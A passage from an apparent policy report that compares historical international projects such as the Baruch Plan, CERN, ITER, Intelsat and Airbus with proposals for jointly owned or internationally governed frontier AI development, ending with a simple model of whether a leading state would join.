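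The threshold would also have to keep falling as engineers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. Uranium enrichment became more efficient in a similar way. Barnard and colleagues observed that enrichment plants were huge and used a lot of power, but that no law of nature required this. Later centrifuges needed a small fraction of the power, and several countries built them in secret.

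Weights break the analogy most clearly. A connection of ten gigabits per second can carry Kimi K2's 1,000 gigabytes of weights in

(1,000 × 8) ÷ 10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Baruch worried that a stolen plant would leave the world only 12 months to respond. A government that seized an international AI laboratory's data centre could have a working copy of its best model the same day, and it could take one secretly without seizing anything. Spreading the laboratory over several countries, which was the main safeguard in 1946, would create more places to steal from.

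AI developers can also do something equivalent to denaturing by training a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it. But someone with the weights can retrain the model, as Perplexity did to remove DeepSeek's censorship. Retraining usually takes far less effort than separating plutonium from a denaturant.

The consultants thought that theory would spread but that practical experience would take years to acquire. This is partly true of AI, where a few thousand people know how to run the largest training jobs. But those people can change employers, and an international owner could not stop them from taking their knowledge with them.

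Zaidi and Dafoe add differences in incentives. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but nobody knows of a level at which more capable AI would stop being useful. In 1946 the American government could offer Oak Ridge and Hanford to the world because it owned them. To offer frontier AI, it would first have to buy or seize the companies, or persuade them to sell. Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI in 2021 as more public and widely held than nuclear technology had been. That is less true at the end of 2026, when the leading companies keep the weights of their best models secret.

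### A Baruch Plan for AI

In June 2024, Guerreschi proposed a "Baruch Plan for AI" in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*. He blames the veto for the original plan's failure and wants to make the treaty differently. As few as seven diverse countries would agree on rules for an assembly, then invite all the others. The United States and China could join only together. Richer, more populous and more powerful countries would have more votes until poorer ones caught up in literacy and internet access.

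The assembly would set up a safety institute and a jointly governed laboratory, which would cost at least $15 billion. Public money and private investors would pay for it, and countries that joined early would get the largest economic benefits. Guerreschi hopes that Taiwan, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel, which hold important parts of the supply chain, would give the group some leverage over the superpowers.

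His model is the American constitution of 1787, which took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. But it bound only the states that ratified. Rhode Island stayed out until 1790, when it ratified under threat of trade restrictions from a much larger neighbour. Seven countries without the United States or China would lack the leverage to make such threats, except perhaps through Taiwan's chip factories, and Taiwan depends on American protection. A superpower could therefore still refuse to join, even if changing the procedure removed its formal veto.

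Unlike the Atomic Development Authority, the laboratory would also start without a monopoly, the feature that mattered most to the consultants because they thought rivalry would defeat any system of control. Until both superpowers joined, Guerreschi's laboratory would be one more competitor, and he would have it research superintelligence in case it needed to build it first. It would not be a rich competitor either, since Anthropic alone raised more than five times the laboratory's minimum budget when it listed its shares in November.

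Others take different lessons from 1946. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It regards this sacrifice as largely symbolic, so it wants agreements that make it politically easier. That underrates what the Soviet Union would have given up, including the secrecy of its military sites. Signore Galilei suspects that a monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

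Under partial enforcement, governments could still use the red-light rule by agreeing that every data centre above a certain size must be on a public list. An unlisted data centre would then be a violation whatever it was doing, and nobody would have to transfer any property. But the companies and countries with data centres on the list would go on competing, and Barnard and colleagues would have expected that competition to wreck the agreement.

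## Laboratories shared by governments: CERN and proposals modelled on it

The Atomic Development Authority was never created, but eight years after Baruch's speech a group of European governments founded a jointly owned laboratory for nuclear physics. CERN, near Geneva, collides particles to find out what matter is made of, and has nothing to do with bombs or power stations. Its success is a major reason people think governments could share an AI laboratory too. But they use "CERN for AI" to describe very different plans, including a worldwide monopoly much like the one the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

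### How CERN works

Ten governments agreed in February 1952 to plan a shared laboratory, according to *The European Organisation for Nuclear Research*, a page from CVCE, a Luxembourg archive of European history. Britain and Greece joined them in signing the founding treaty, the *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research*, which opened for signature in July 1953 and took effect in September 1954. Slovenia became CERN's 25th member in June 2025. About ten more countries are associate members, which pay less and have no vote.

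CERN owns its machines, and its member states hold no shares and receive no dividends. Each state sends two delegates to the governing Council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has a single vote. The Council normally decides by simple majority, as Chatham House explains in an essay on using CERN as a model for AI. Each country's contribution depends on its national income. In CERN's table for 2026, Germany owes about 250 million Swiss francs out of a total of roughly 1.23 billion, some 120 times as much as Estonia, which owes about 2 million and has the same vote.

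The largest contributors have some protection. Under the voting rules printed on CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), a Finance Committee recommendation needs support from a majority of states and from states that together pay at least 51% of all contributions. But these recommendations do not bind the Council, which can decide by counting states alone.

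Governments also watch how much of the money they give CERN goes to their own companies. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* gives each country a *return coefficient*, which is its companies' share of the value of supply contracts divided by its share of the budget. A country that pays 2% of the budget and wins 1% of the contracts by value has a coefficient of 0.5. CERN calls a country with a coefficient below 1 "poorly balanced".

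Under Article II of its treaty, as published by Britain's foreign ministry, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Rolf Heuer, a former director-general, said on CERN's website that the commitments to pure research and publication had kept collaboration between scientists from all countries peaceful.

CERN applied the same openness to the World Wide Web. Tim Berners-Lee invented it there in 1989 to help physicists share information, and in 1993 CERN gave the software away. American companies made most of the money from work that European taxpayers had funded. Governments accepted this because they had not expected a physics laboratory to produce anything so profitable. A government that spent billions on an AI model would expect a return from the start.

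A majority of the owners can still exclude a country. The Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, though Russian physicists can still read everything that CERN publishes. CERN waived Ukraine's whole contribution for 2026, and the other members covered it in proportion to their own shares (CERN, 2026).

### ITER, a laboratory shared by rivals

The United States and China are not members of CERN, but both belong to ITER, a project to build an experimental reactor in southern France that produces energy by fusing light atoms. The other members are the EU, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. All seven members signed the agreement in 2006, and all have a right to the knowledge that the project produces.

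The EU bears five elevenths of the construction cost, and the other six members bear one eleventh each. Members provide about 90% of this in kind, by delivering parts instead of money. They wanted their own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they divided even single components between countries. South Korea and the EU, for example, each make sections of the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas. In 2022, engineers found that the edges of some sections did not match the design closely enough for welding, and the repairs took years. ITER's managers could not simply switch manufacturers, because the members' agencies held the contracts.

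In 2006, ITER's members hoped to build the reactor for about €5 billion and start it in 2016. By 2024, its managers expected research to begin in 2034, and the estimated cost had reached roughly €25 billion. Sharing the project among governments explains only part of the delay and added cost, since nobody had built such a machine before and the pandemic closed factories. The partnership has nevertheless survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia remained a member and delivered a large magnet the following year.

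ITER also acquired private rivals. When the governments signed, no company was close to building a comparable reactor. By August 2025, the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems had raised almost $3 billion. It hoped to get more energy out of fusion than it put in, and to do so years before ITER's first experiments. A shared AI laboratory would have much richer rivals from the day it opened.

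### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the idea official support in 2024, when she promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, welcomed this in *CERN for AI* because they thought no European government or company could afford to compete alone. The think tank followed their report with a detailed design early in 2025.

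The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes making the laboratory a Joint Undertaking, a legal body that the EU can create for research with governments and companies. The think tank rejected CERN's legal form because negotiating a new treaty organisation takes years. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it, but it then struggled to hire and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

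The founding members would be the EU, its close economic partners, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and could use the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and get only the less sensitive work. Politicians from the member countries would sit on the governing board. One expert panel would advise the board on the laboratory's mission, and another on when to enlarge or release its models. Companies could advise and invest but would not have executive power. Strategic decisions could require a large majority both of all full members and of the founders, so that newcomers could not outvote the founders on the laboratory's purpose.

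The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. If spread evenly, the total would come to about eight times what CERN's members pay each year. At least a quarter of its resources would go to basic research on making AI reliable, because its managers might otherwise favour quick results.

The rules on openness would depend on how dangerous a model was. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. If publication became too risky, it would license the weights to companies it had vetted. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own servers and sell access to them. This is a sensible way to balance access and safety, but the laboratory would become less open, and so less like CERN, as its models improved.

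*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and compute but too little to reach the frontier alone. The partnership would exclude the United States and China. The paper argues that without it, these countries must choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind economically and militarily. The founders would decide whether to publish the models, license them or run them centrally.

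Their evidence on talent is weaker than it looks. They say that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this includes anyone born elsewhere, such as a Canadian who has spent her whole career at Google in California. The figure shows how many people the partnership could try to recruit, but gives little indication of how many would come.

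In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, proposes a project that the United States would ideally lead and that China would join before too long. A growing group of companies and countries would start by making chips and data centres secure enough to prevent the theft of weights. They would then work together on safety and agree on how much risk to accept. They would wait until after these steps to combine their compute and researchers and build AI far more capable than people. They would share this AI with the world, mostly in weaker versions.

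He puts security first because a project that pooled everyone's best methods would be the world's most valuable target for thieves. The main benefit he expects is time, since a single project with a long lead could stop to fix a safety problem, which equally advanced companies cannot easily do. To get started, one company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its offer to 3%. Participants could also sign contracts that bind them only once enough others have signed.

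Brundage suggests that people chosen at random could make some decisions, so that a country with a secret project of its own could not vote to slow the shared one. But he acknowledges that he has not worked out most of the voting rules, how companies would earn money, or whether to allow military work. CERN's founders could settle the last two questions in one article of their treaty because so little depended on the answers.

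*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most drastic plan. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments that signed its treaty would order cloud companies to block all other training runs above a set size, and would stop exporting advanced chips to countries that stayed out. Companies could still make narrow tools, such as programs that read medical scans.

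This applies the red-light rule of 1946 to compute, and the threshold is hard to choose. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and expected to lower the limit over time. A group of public institutions used about six times that many to train the Swiss model Apertus, so the limit would have prohibited them from training it, even though it was well behind the frontier when it came out.

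MAGIC would also reverse CERN's rule on publication. It would keep its systems off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and have them sign secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences. Even researchers from member countries would see results only after vetting. The reason is that safety research can spread dangerous abilities. For example, a method for getting the same performance from a smaller, better-understood model might make the largest models much more powerful.

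*Taking control* (2023), a related set of policy proposals, says MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of the most dangerous AI. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule that would provide it. They say that all countries could join and that members would share the benefits equitably, but also that the research itself might have to be limited to a much narrower group. They deliberately do not address whether governments would agree to any of this.

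| Plan | Who would hold the weights | Who would vote | Who could use the results | Would private development continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European laboratory | The laboratory, and licensed companies for some models | Full member states | Anyone, for open models; approved companies or paying customers for the rest | Yes |
| Partnership of bridge powers | The founders would decide | The founders would decide | Members first | Yes |
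| Brundage's coalition | The project, for its best models | Mostly undecided | Everyone, mostly in weaker versions | Yes, below the frontier |
| MAGIC | The consortium | Not specified | Member states | Only below a limit on compute |

Legal title gets little attention in any of these plans. A Joint Undertaking can own property, so title is reasonably clear in the European design. Brundage's coalition could work even if companies kept title to what they contributed, as long as they gave up sole control over it.

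### What the EU has paid for

The EU has mainly paid for shared computers. By October 2025 it had selected 19 AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres that help researchers and startups. The largest machine, Jupiter in Germany, has 24,000 AI chips. The Centre for Future Generations objects that the programme spends at most €400 million on any one site and has no research strategy of its own.

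Five planned "gigafactories" would have more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues value the EU's commitments to all this infrastructure at more than €20 billion. But that figure is for commitments rather than money already spent, and under the Commission's plan private investors would cover most of the cost of each gigafactory.

Much less money has gone to shared research. In November 2025, the Commission launched RAISE, a pilot that brings together computing time, data and funding for scientists who use AI. It was the closest the EU had come to von der Leyen's promise. It started with €107 million, less than 0.5 per cent of what the Centre for Future Generations had asked for. OpenEuroLLM is a consortium that trains open models on public supercomputers. The EU provides a little over half of its budget of about €37 million.

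EuroHPC shows that countries can own compute together. It has more than 30 member countries and owns its largest supercomputers. The EU distributes the computing time it has paid for among users across Europe, and the host country uses the rest. This works smoothly, but no government has yet had a strong reason to withhold the machines' output from the others.

### Where particle physics differs from AI

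CERN's members can publish everything because findings such as the mass of the Higgs boson have no military use. By contrast, the US government restricted the AI model Mythos 5 within days because it feared cyberattacks. If a shared laboratory made a model that capable, its members would have to decide who could use it, and they would probably disagree. CERN's history offers almost no guidance on settling such disputes.

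CERN also had no private competitors, since no company could make money by finding new particles. Physicists who wanted to use the largest collider had to go there, on public salaries. AI researchers can choose between several companies that pay far more than a public laboratory and have better models. Chatham House warns that a public laboratory working behind the frontier might find it hard to attract these researchers, and would depend on the companies for information about the most capable systems.

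The members of an AI laboratory would also have to pay for new equipment more often than CERN's do. CERN dug the tunnel for its present collider in the 1980s for an earlier machine, and expects to use it until about 2041. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that AI chips last about four years on average. But an AI laboratory need not be as slow as ITER, because its members could buy chips in batches and start work with the first batch, whereas a collider is useless until the ring is complete.

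Much of the money would also leave the member countries. If half of the laboratory's contract spending went on chips from companies outside the membership, such as Nvidia, the members' average return coefficient by CERN's measure would be only 0.5, and most would count as poorly balanced. Finance ministers who accept a poor balance for a machine built largely by European companies might not accept it for one full of chips designed in America and made in Taiwan.

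The comparison with CERN works best for a laboratory that only studies safety, which Chatham House describes as one version of the idea. Such a laboratory could publish tests of models' reliability, tools for auditing them and data for detecting bias. These would be public goods that companies have little reason to pay for. But the laboratory would need access to the companies' models, which companies might share late or not at all. Aircraft makers have to share safety information by law, and governments could impose a similar duty on AI companies without owning any part of them.

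### International, or the AI of a larger bloc

CERN started within the Western bloc. Of its twelve founders, only Yugoslavia was communist, and it had broken with Stalin. In 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies set up their own institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The division did little harm to outsiders, because physicists anywhere, including the Soviet Union, could read CERN's results, and within a few years the two laboratories were exchanging staff.

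A European AI laboratory could do the same only with the models it was willing to publish. A Kenyan hospital could download those models, but it would have no vote on the laboratory's work and might be unable to use its best models. Abecassis and colleagues list privileged access for members' industries among the benefits of their partnership, so the hospital's competitors in member countries would have an advantage over it by design. These laboratories would therefore do better than an American or Chinese one on the test of national control, but their members could still jointly withdraw a model.

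Abecassis and colleagues reply that a group of countries with different interests would find it harder to decide to withhold a model than a single state would. This is plausible in an ordinary dispute, since Estonia would have little reason to punish Kenya for a disagreement with France. It is less convincing in a security crisis, especially under the European plan, which would choose members for their loyalty to one another.

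Outsiders might gain more from having another supplier. If the US government cut off a model, the hospital could switch to the European one, much as phones can use Galileo when GPS fails. But this benefit comes from competition, so a strong European company could provide it too. The European supplier also wouldn't be fully independent, because frontier training in practice requires American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. The US government could stop the laboratory by restricting its next chip order.

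MAGIC could be far more international than these plans if the United States, China and most other countries joined. It would also place heavier restrictions on any country that refused. A state outside CERN can still build a collider, whereas a state outside MAGIC would lose access to advanced chips and have no vote in the only laboratory allowed to use them for frontier training. Even for members, CERN's voting rule would be hard to defend, because it would give Estonia the same vote as India, which has about a thousand times as many people. This disparity may not matter when the Council is choosing a particle detector, but it would be a serious problem if the Council were deciding which AI systems anyone in the world could have.

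## International companies and worldwide shareholding

CERN gives every member state one vote, but a company can divide votes by how much each owner invests or how much it uses the service. Two proposals for AI are modeled on companies that governments built together, the satellite operator Intelsat and the aircraft maker Airbus. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AI with an ordinary corporation and invite people around the world to buy its shares.

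### Intelsat

In 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that the United States would set up a worldwide satellite system for telephone calls and television. The telephone company AT&T was already planning its own system. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain that officials disliked AT&T's plan because it would mainly have served rich countries, while the officials also wanted to reach developing countries to win them away from Soviet influence. In 1962 Congress therefore created COMSAT, a private company, to build a system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares and the general public held the rest.

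In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that set up Intelsat. The preamble to the *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (Philippine Supreme Court E-Library, 1964) repeats a UN resolution that satellite communications should be available "on a global and non-discriminatory basis". Intelsat owned the satellites, COMSAT managed them, and each member could own the ground stations on its territory.

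Each country's share depended on its expected use, so a country that expected to make 2% of the calls put up about 2% of the capital and had about 2% of the votes. The first estimates of use were based on international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including the domestic calls favoured the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with about 60% of the votes, and the rules for admitting new members ensured that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

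The United States could block any decision, but it needed a further 12.5% of the votes to pass fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed at least some European votes. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. The Europeans could then only delay a decision if the other three countries supported it. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

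Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The members then negotiated a permanent treaty, which opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system, and COMSAT had lost management of the system by 1979. A new assembly gave each country one vote, while the board that ran the company still voted by shares. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), as published by DIPublico, let a government name a telecommunications company to sign the operating agreement in its place, so many of the shareholders were national telephone companies.

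The United States accepted a smaller share because it had mainly wanted speed and early control. It had already got its way on the type of satellite, which mattered for reaching poor countries. It also had power that did not depend on its votes, because only the Americans could launch a Western country's large satellites until Europe developed the Ariane rocket in 1979. In 1974 the United States launched Symphonie, a satellite built by France and Germany, on condition that they not use it commercially. American chips could give Washington the same kind of hold over a jointly owned AI company.

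Intelsat lost its public character when it faced competition. It had to serve every country without price discrimination, so when rivals and undersea fibre cables forced prices down on the busy routes between rich countries, it had to charge poor countries less too. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Telecommunications* that many members thought this duty made it hard to compete. The rich members lost interest, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to win over poor countries with cheap telephone calls.

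Congress also used its power over the American market to press Intelsat's other owners to give up public ownership, although the United States could no longer outvote them. The law in OpenJurist's *47 USC 763* set a deadline of April 2001 for Intelsat to become a private company and required a sale of shares that would "substantially dilute" the former members' stake. Regulators were to apply these terms when granting licences. On 18 July 2001, Intelsat transferred its assets to a private successor, in which the members received shares.

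### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar draw mainly political lessons from this history. Intelsat took only two years to set up because a small group negotiated first and left the hardest questions for later, and the United States gained from including allies even though it could have built the system alone. They do not claim that a joint AGI project would be desirable, and they acknowledge that AGI would have far more military uses than satellites did. Governments also paid for much of the early satellite technology, whereas companies own nearly all AI chips.

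In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty. He thinks most of its details are probably wrong but wants to give people something concrete to criticise. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree to stop frontier training outside it.

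The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that stayed out of the race and did not attack members, with half divided equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes.

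This limit on American power is weaker than it looks. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares could carry votes, and the American portion of those votes would be

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%,

which is just over two-thirds. MacAskill's summary adds that two-thirds of the founders must agree to a major decision, which would close the gap, but his draft treaty leaves this condition out. A treaty would have to include it, or count votes as a percentage of all shares, for the allies to have a reliable veto.

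His physical safeguards are stronger. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of them agreed. If this worked, the American government could seize every data centre on its soil and still not have a usable copy of the model, but a single decrypted copy would defeat the safeguard.

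Countries outside the group would get some of the benefit but almost no control. On current population figures, Kenya's free stake would be about 0.06%, while a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment.

Countries that kept training frontier models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. The original Intelsat had no comparable penalty for staying out, and the Soviet Union set up a smaller rival.

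MacAskill also copies the interim stage. Members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. For satellites, the interim stage let the Europeans gain influence as their technology improved. With AGI, early decisions could matter far more than later ones, and a country that controlled the first system might no longer need its partners' consent.

### Airbus and a public AI company

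In the late 1960s several European countries had aircraft makers, but each was too small to compete with Boeing. France and Germany founded Airbus as a consortium in 1970, and Spain and Britain joined later. The national firms remained separate companies. France did the final assembly, Germany built fuselages, Britain built wings and Spain built tails. Governments lent much of the money for each new model and were repaid from sales, so taxpayers bore part of the loss if an aircraft failed.

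The partners merged their Airbus businesses into a single company in 2001. Anyone can now buy its shares, although the French, German and Spanish states together still own about a quarter. In 2003, 33 years after it was founded, Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time. That was fast enough for a product that airlines keep for decades, but an AI developer could not wait nearly so long to overtake its rivals.

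*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" for countries such as Canada, Japan, France, Germany, Singapore and Switzerland. Each country would choose a national partner, which could be a private firm like France's Mistral or a public laboratory like Japan's RIKEN. The partners would share chips and staff, train base models together and sell them through one API. Each partner would then adapt the models to its own languages and run them in local data centres.

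Tan and colleagues think the company could start with ten people, who could build a first product in three months from existing open models, with about $150,000 of computing time. Later, governments could buy shares, promise to use the models in public services, or offer cheap access to public data and supercomputers. To limit political interference, governments would set no permanent national quotas for the work and would plan in advance how to close the company if it failed.

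Public obligations are optional in this design. A country could run its partner as a public utility, which would have to offer everyone affordable access while a regulator limited its profits. Suppose the utility bought €3 billion of chips, wrote them off evenly over three years and was allowed to earn 6% a year on their value. In the first year it could charge customers €1 billion to cover the chips' loss of value, €180 million in profit, and its running costs. It would have little reason to exploit its customers' data, but it could raise its profits by buying more chips than it needed.

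Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, would go further on access by giving the base models away. They estimate that national laboratories and firms could then move up to 70% of their budgets for basic training to other work. Giving the models away would make the results far more public but leave the company with less to sell.

The main weakness is a lack of money. Tan and colleagues count over $18 billion in public commitments to AI infrastructure across the G7 in 2024–25. Anthropic raised more than four times as much in its stock-market listing alone. They also concede that the comparison with aircraft is imperfect. Airbus sold to a few airlines, many of them state-owned, so governments could guarantee demand. Guaranteeing demand from hundreds of millions of chatbot users would be harder, though not impossible. Even in France, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the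 market by mid-2025.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a model in which one or more ordinary corporations would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States, and people, pension funds and governments everywhere could buy shares. Rival countries such as China could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom hopes that a country with a stake in the leading company would feel less need to race against it or sabotage it.

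He considers existing arrangements a rough version of this model. They have moved closer to it since he wrote, because Anthropic, then private, is now listed on the Nasdaq. His proposal is therefore partly an argument against nationalisation, which would shut out foreign investors.

The company could issue several classes of share with the same right to profits but different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, class A, B and C shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy class A. Classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI, and some class C shares could go to founders.

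| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 900 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

A founder with six class C shares would have a majority of the votes (6,000 of 11,800) and receive 0.6% of the profits. If China bought 200 class A shares, the most that a 20% limit would allow, it would receive 20% of the profits and have 1.7% of the votes.

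Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread. The same structure could achieve that. If ten public funds on different continents each held one class C share, they would jointly control the company while owning 1% of it. But the founders would have to agree to give up those votes, and would probably charge much more for them than for ordinary shares.

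The table compares the designs on the five senses of "public".

| Design | Ownership | Control | Access | Benefit | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Intelsat | Members, by use | The United States, with allied votes on major decisions | Open to all countries | Users and investing members | Member governments |
| Intelsat for AGI | States and private investors | The United States on most questions | Best for members; restricted for others in good standing | Shareholders, with 10% for countries in good standing | Mainly the founding governments |
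| Airbus for AI | National firms and laboratories, perhaps with state shares | The joint company and its national partners | Customers, or everyone if the models are open | Mostly the participating countries | National regulators, where a country chooses the utility model |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who can buy shares | Whoever has the votes, within the host's laws | Customers, on the company's terms | Shareholders, and governments through tax | Shareholders, and the host's regulators and courts |

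Bostrom's model has the most international ownership, but the owners would still be private unless governments or public funds bought shares. Someone who accepts premise 1, that the main division is between public and private control, would therefore see it as little improvement.

### Who could afford the shares

The obvious objection is that wealth would decide who owned AGI. A stake proportional to Kenya's population would be about 0.7% of the shares. In a company worth $1 trillion, that would cost $7 billion, roughly a fifth of the Kenyan government's annual budget.

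Bostrom agrees that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but says this should be compared with realistic alternatives. An American national project, for example, would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares inequality in the two cases using the *Gini coefficient*, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that it is 0.90–0.92 for the world's shareholdings and would be about 0.96 for a national project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any.

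The comparison shows that national ownership is very unequal on a world scale. But the difference is small, and it concerns only how shares are spread. Votes could be far more concentrated if the company had several classes of shares. The comparison also doesn't show who would gain. A rich Kenyan would do better under Bostrom's model, an American without savings would do better under a national fund like the one Sanders proposes, and a poor Kenyan would get nothing directly from either.

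Bostrom adds that charities, religious organisations and national funds could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and that governments would tax some of the profits and spend the money on their citizens. But most of the company's own tax would go to the host country, which he concedes gives other countries a reason to prefer an organisation modelled on Intelsat.

People who invested early would also gain the most. Someone who bought in when a company was worth $1 billion would have 1,000 times their original stake by the time it was worth $1 trillion. If its value then tripled, the new worldwide shareholders would triple their money, while the early investor would have 3,000 times the original stake. Opening the company to worldwide shareholders would not undo the earlier thousandfold gain, and might make it easier for early investors to sell their shares.

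Bostrom considers the reply that AGI might create so much wealth that small stakes would be enough. If one person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away one, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. He doesn't rely on this, since the wealth may never appear, its owners may not be generous, and some people care about being richer than others. Higher taxes on enormous gains would be a more dependable remedy. Bostrom wants the host government to promise not to impose confiscatory taxes, by which he means rates approaching 100%, so his model still allows substantial redistribution.

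### What the host state could still do

A foreign shareholder would depend on the host government's restraint. The US order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models but did not affect anyone's shares. If Kenya had owned part of the company, it would have lost access to those models while keeping its claim on the profits. Bostrom expects the United States to restrict some sales in this way, and he accepts that rivals might therefore build their own AGI even if they held shares.

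The host could also restrict or freeze the shares themselves. An American committee already reviews foreign investments and can block them or limit the investors' voting rights. In a conflict, a government might go further. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. China would have to assume that the same could happen to a 20% stake in an American AGI company.

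Bostrom suggests several protections. The host could promise in laws and treaties not to nationalise the company, and the company could place data centres and weights abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its word. The data centres could also require regular coded messages from a group of countries to keep running. If twelve countries took part and the centres needed messages from at least five, any eight countries could shut the centres down by withholding their messages, but no single country could.

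These measures might well deter a seizure, but most of them have little to do with owning shares. A treaty could give the same codes to countries that owned nothing, and a country that did own shares would keep its codes even if the host froze its investment.

Bostrom expects ownership to protect the company through self-interest, because politicians and wealthy people in many countries, including the host, would defend a company in which they had invested. But the same investors would lose money if a regulator delayed a profitable model for safety reasons. Spreading shares more widely among powerful people would therefore leave fewer of them wanting their governments to regulate the company strictly.

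## Whether leading states would accept international ownership

Bostrom's model would require little of the leading country, which would keep its companies and let foreigners buy shares in them. Plans such as MAGIC would also require it to hand over control. No other country could force it to do so, so these plans depend on its government preferring to share control even if it expects to win the AI race.

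### The leader's choice

Suppose a government believes it has a 70% chance of winning a race to build the most advanced AI. It values winning at 1, and values both losing and a disaster that ruined every country, such as people losing control of an AI system, at 0. A joint project with its rivals would give the government half the value of winning, with a 2% risk of disaster. The risk is low because a project without competitors could stop to fix problems.

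If *r* is the risk of disaster in a race, racing is worth 0.7 × (1 − *r*) to this government, and joining is worth 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. The two are equal when *r* is 30%, since 0.7 × 0.7 is also 0.49. The government should therefore join only if it thinks a race has more than a 30% chance of ending in disaster.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The table changes one of them at a time.

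| Change to the example | The leader joins if it puts the risk in a race above |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Its chance of winning is 90% | 46% |
| Its chance of winning is 55% | 11% |
| It gets 60% of the joint project | 16% |
| The joint project has a 20% risk of disaster | 43% |
| Disaster counts as −1 | 14% |
| Disaster counts as −10 | 4% |

A government that thought it had less than a 49% chance of winning would join even if racing were perfectly safe. Other countries could also offer the leader incentives to join, such as money or chipmaking equipment. Incentives worth a tenth of the prize would have the same effect as raising the leader's share to 60%.

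The rival, with a 30% chance of winning, would accept the other half of the joint project at any level of risk, so the two might still agree on a split that favors the leader. If both put the risk in a race at 10%, racing is worth 0.63 to the leader and 0.27 to the rival. The leader would need about 64% of the joint project and the rival about 28%, which leaves 8% for them to divide.

No split satisfies both states if both are confident enough of winning. Suppose the rival puts its chance of winning at 50%, while the leader still puts its own at 70%. The rival now needs a 46% share and the leader needs 64%, which adds up to 110%.

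The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that governments fight, even when a bargain would leave both sides better off, partly because they hide their real strength and partly because neither can trust the other to keep the bargain once the balance of power shifts. Both problems apply to AI. Laboratories keep their best unreleased models secret, and a leading state that has shared its methods cannot take them back.

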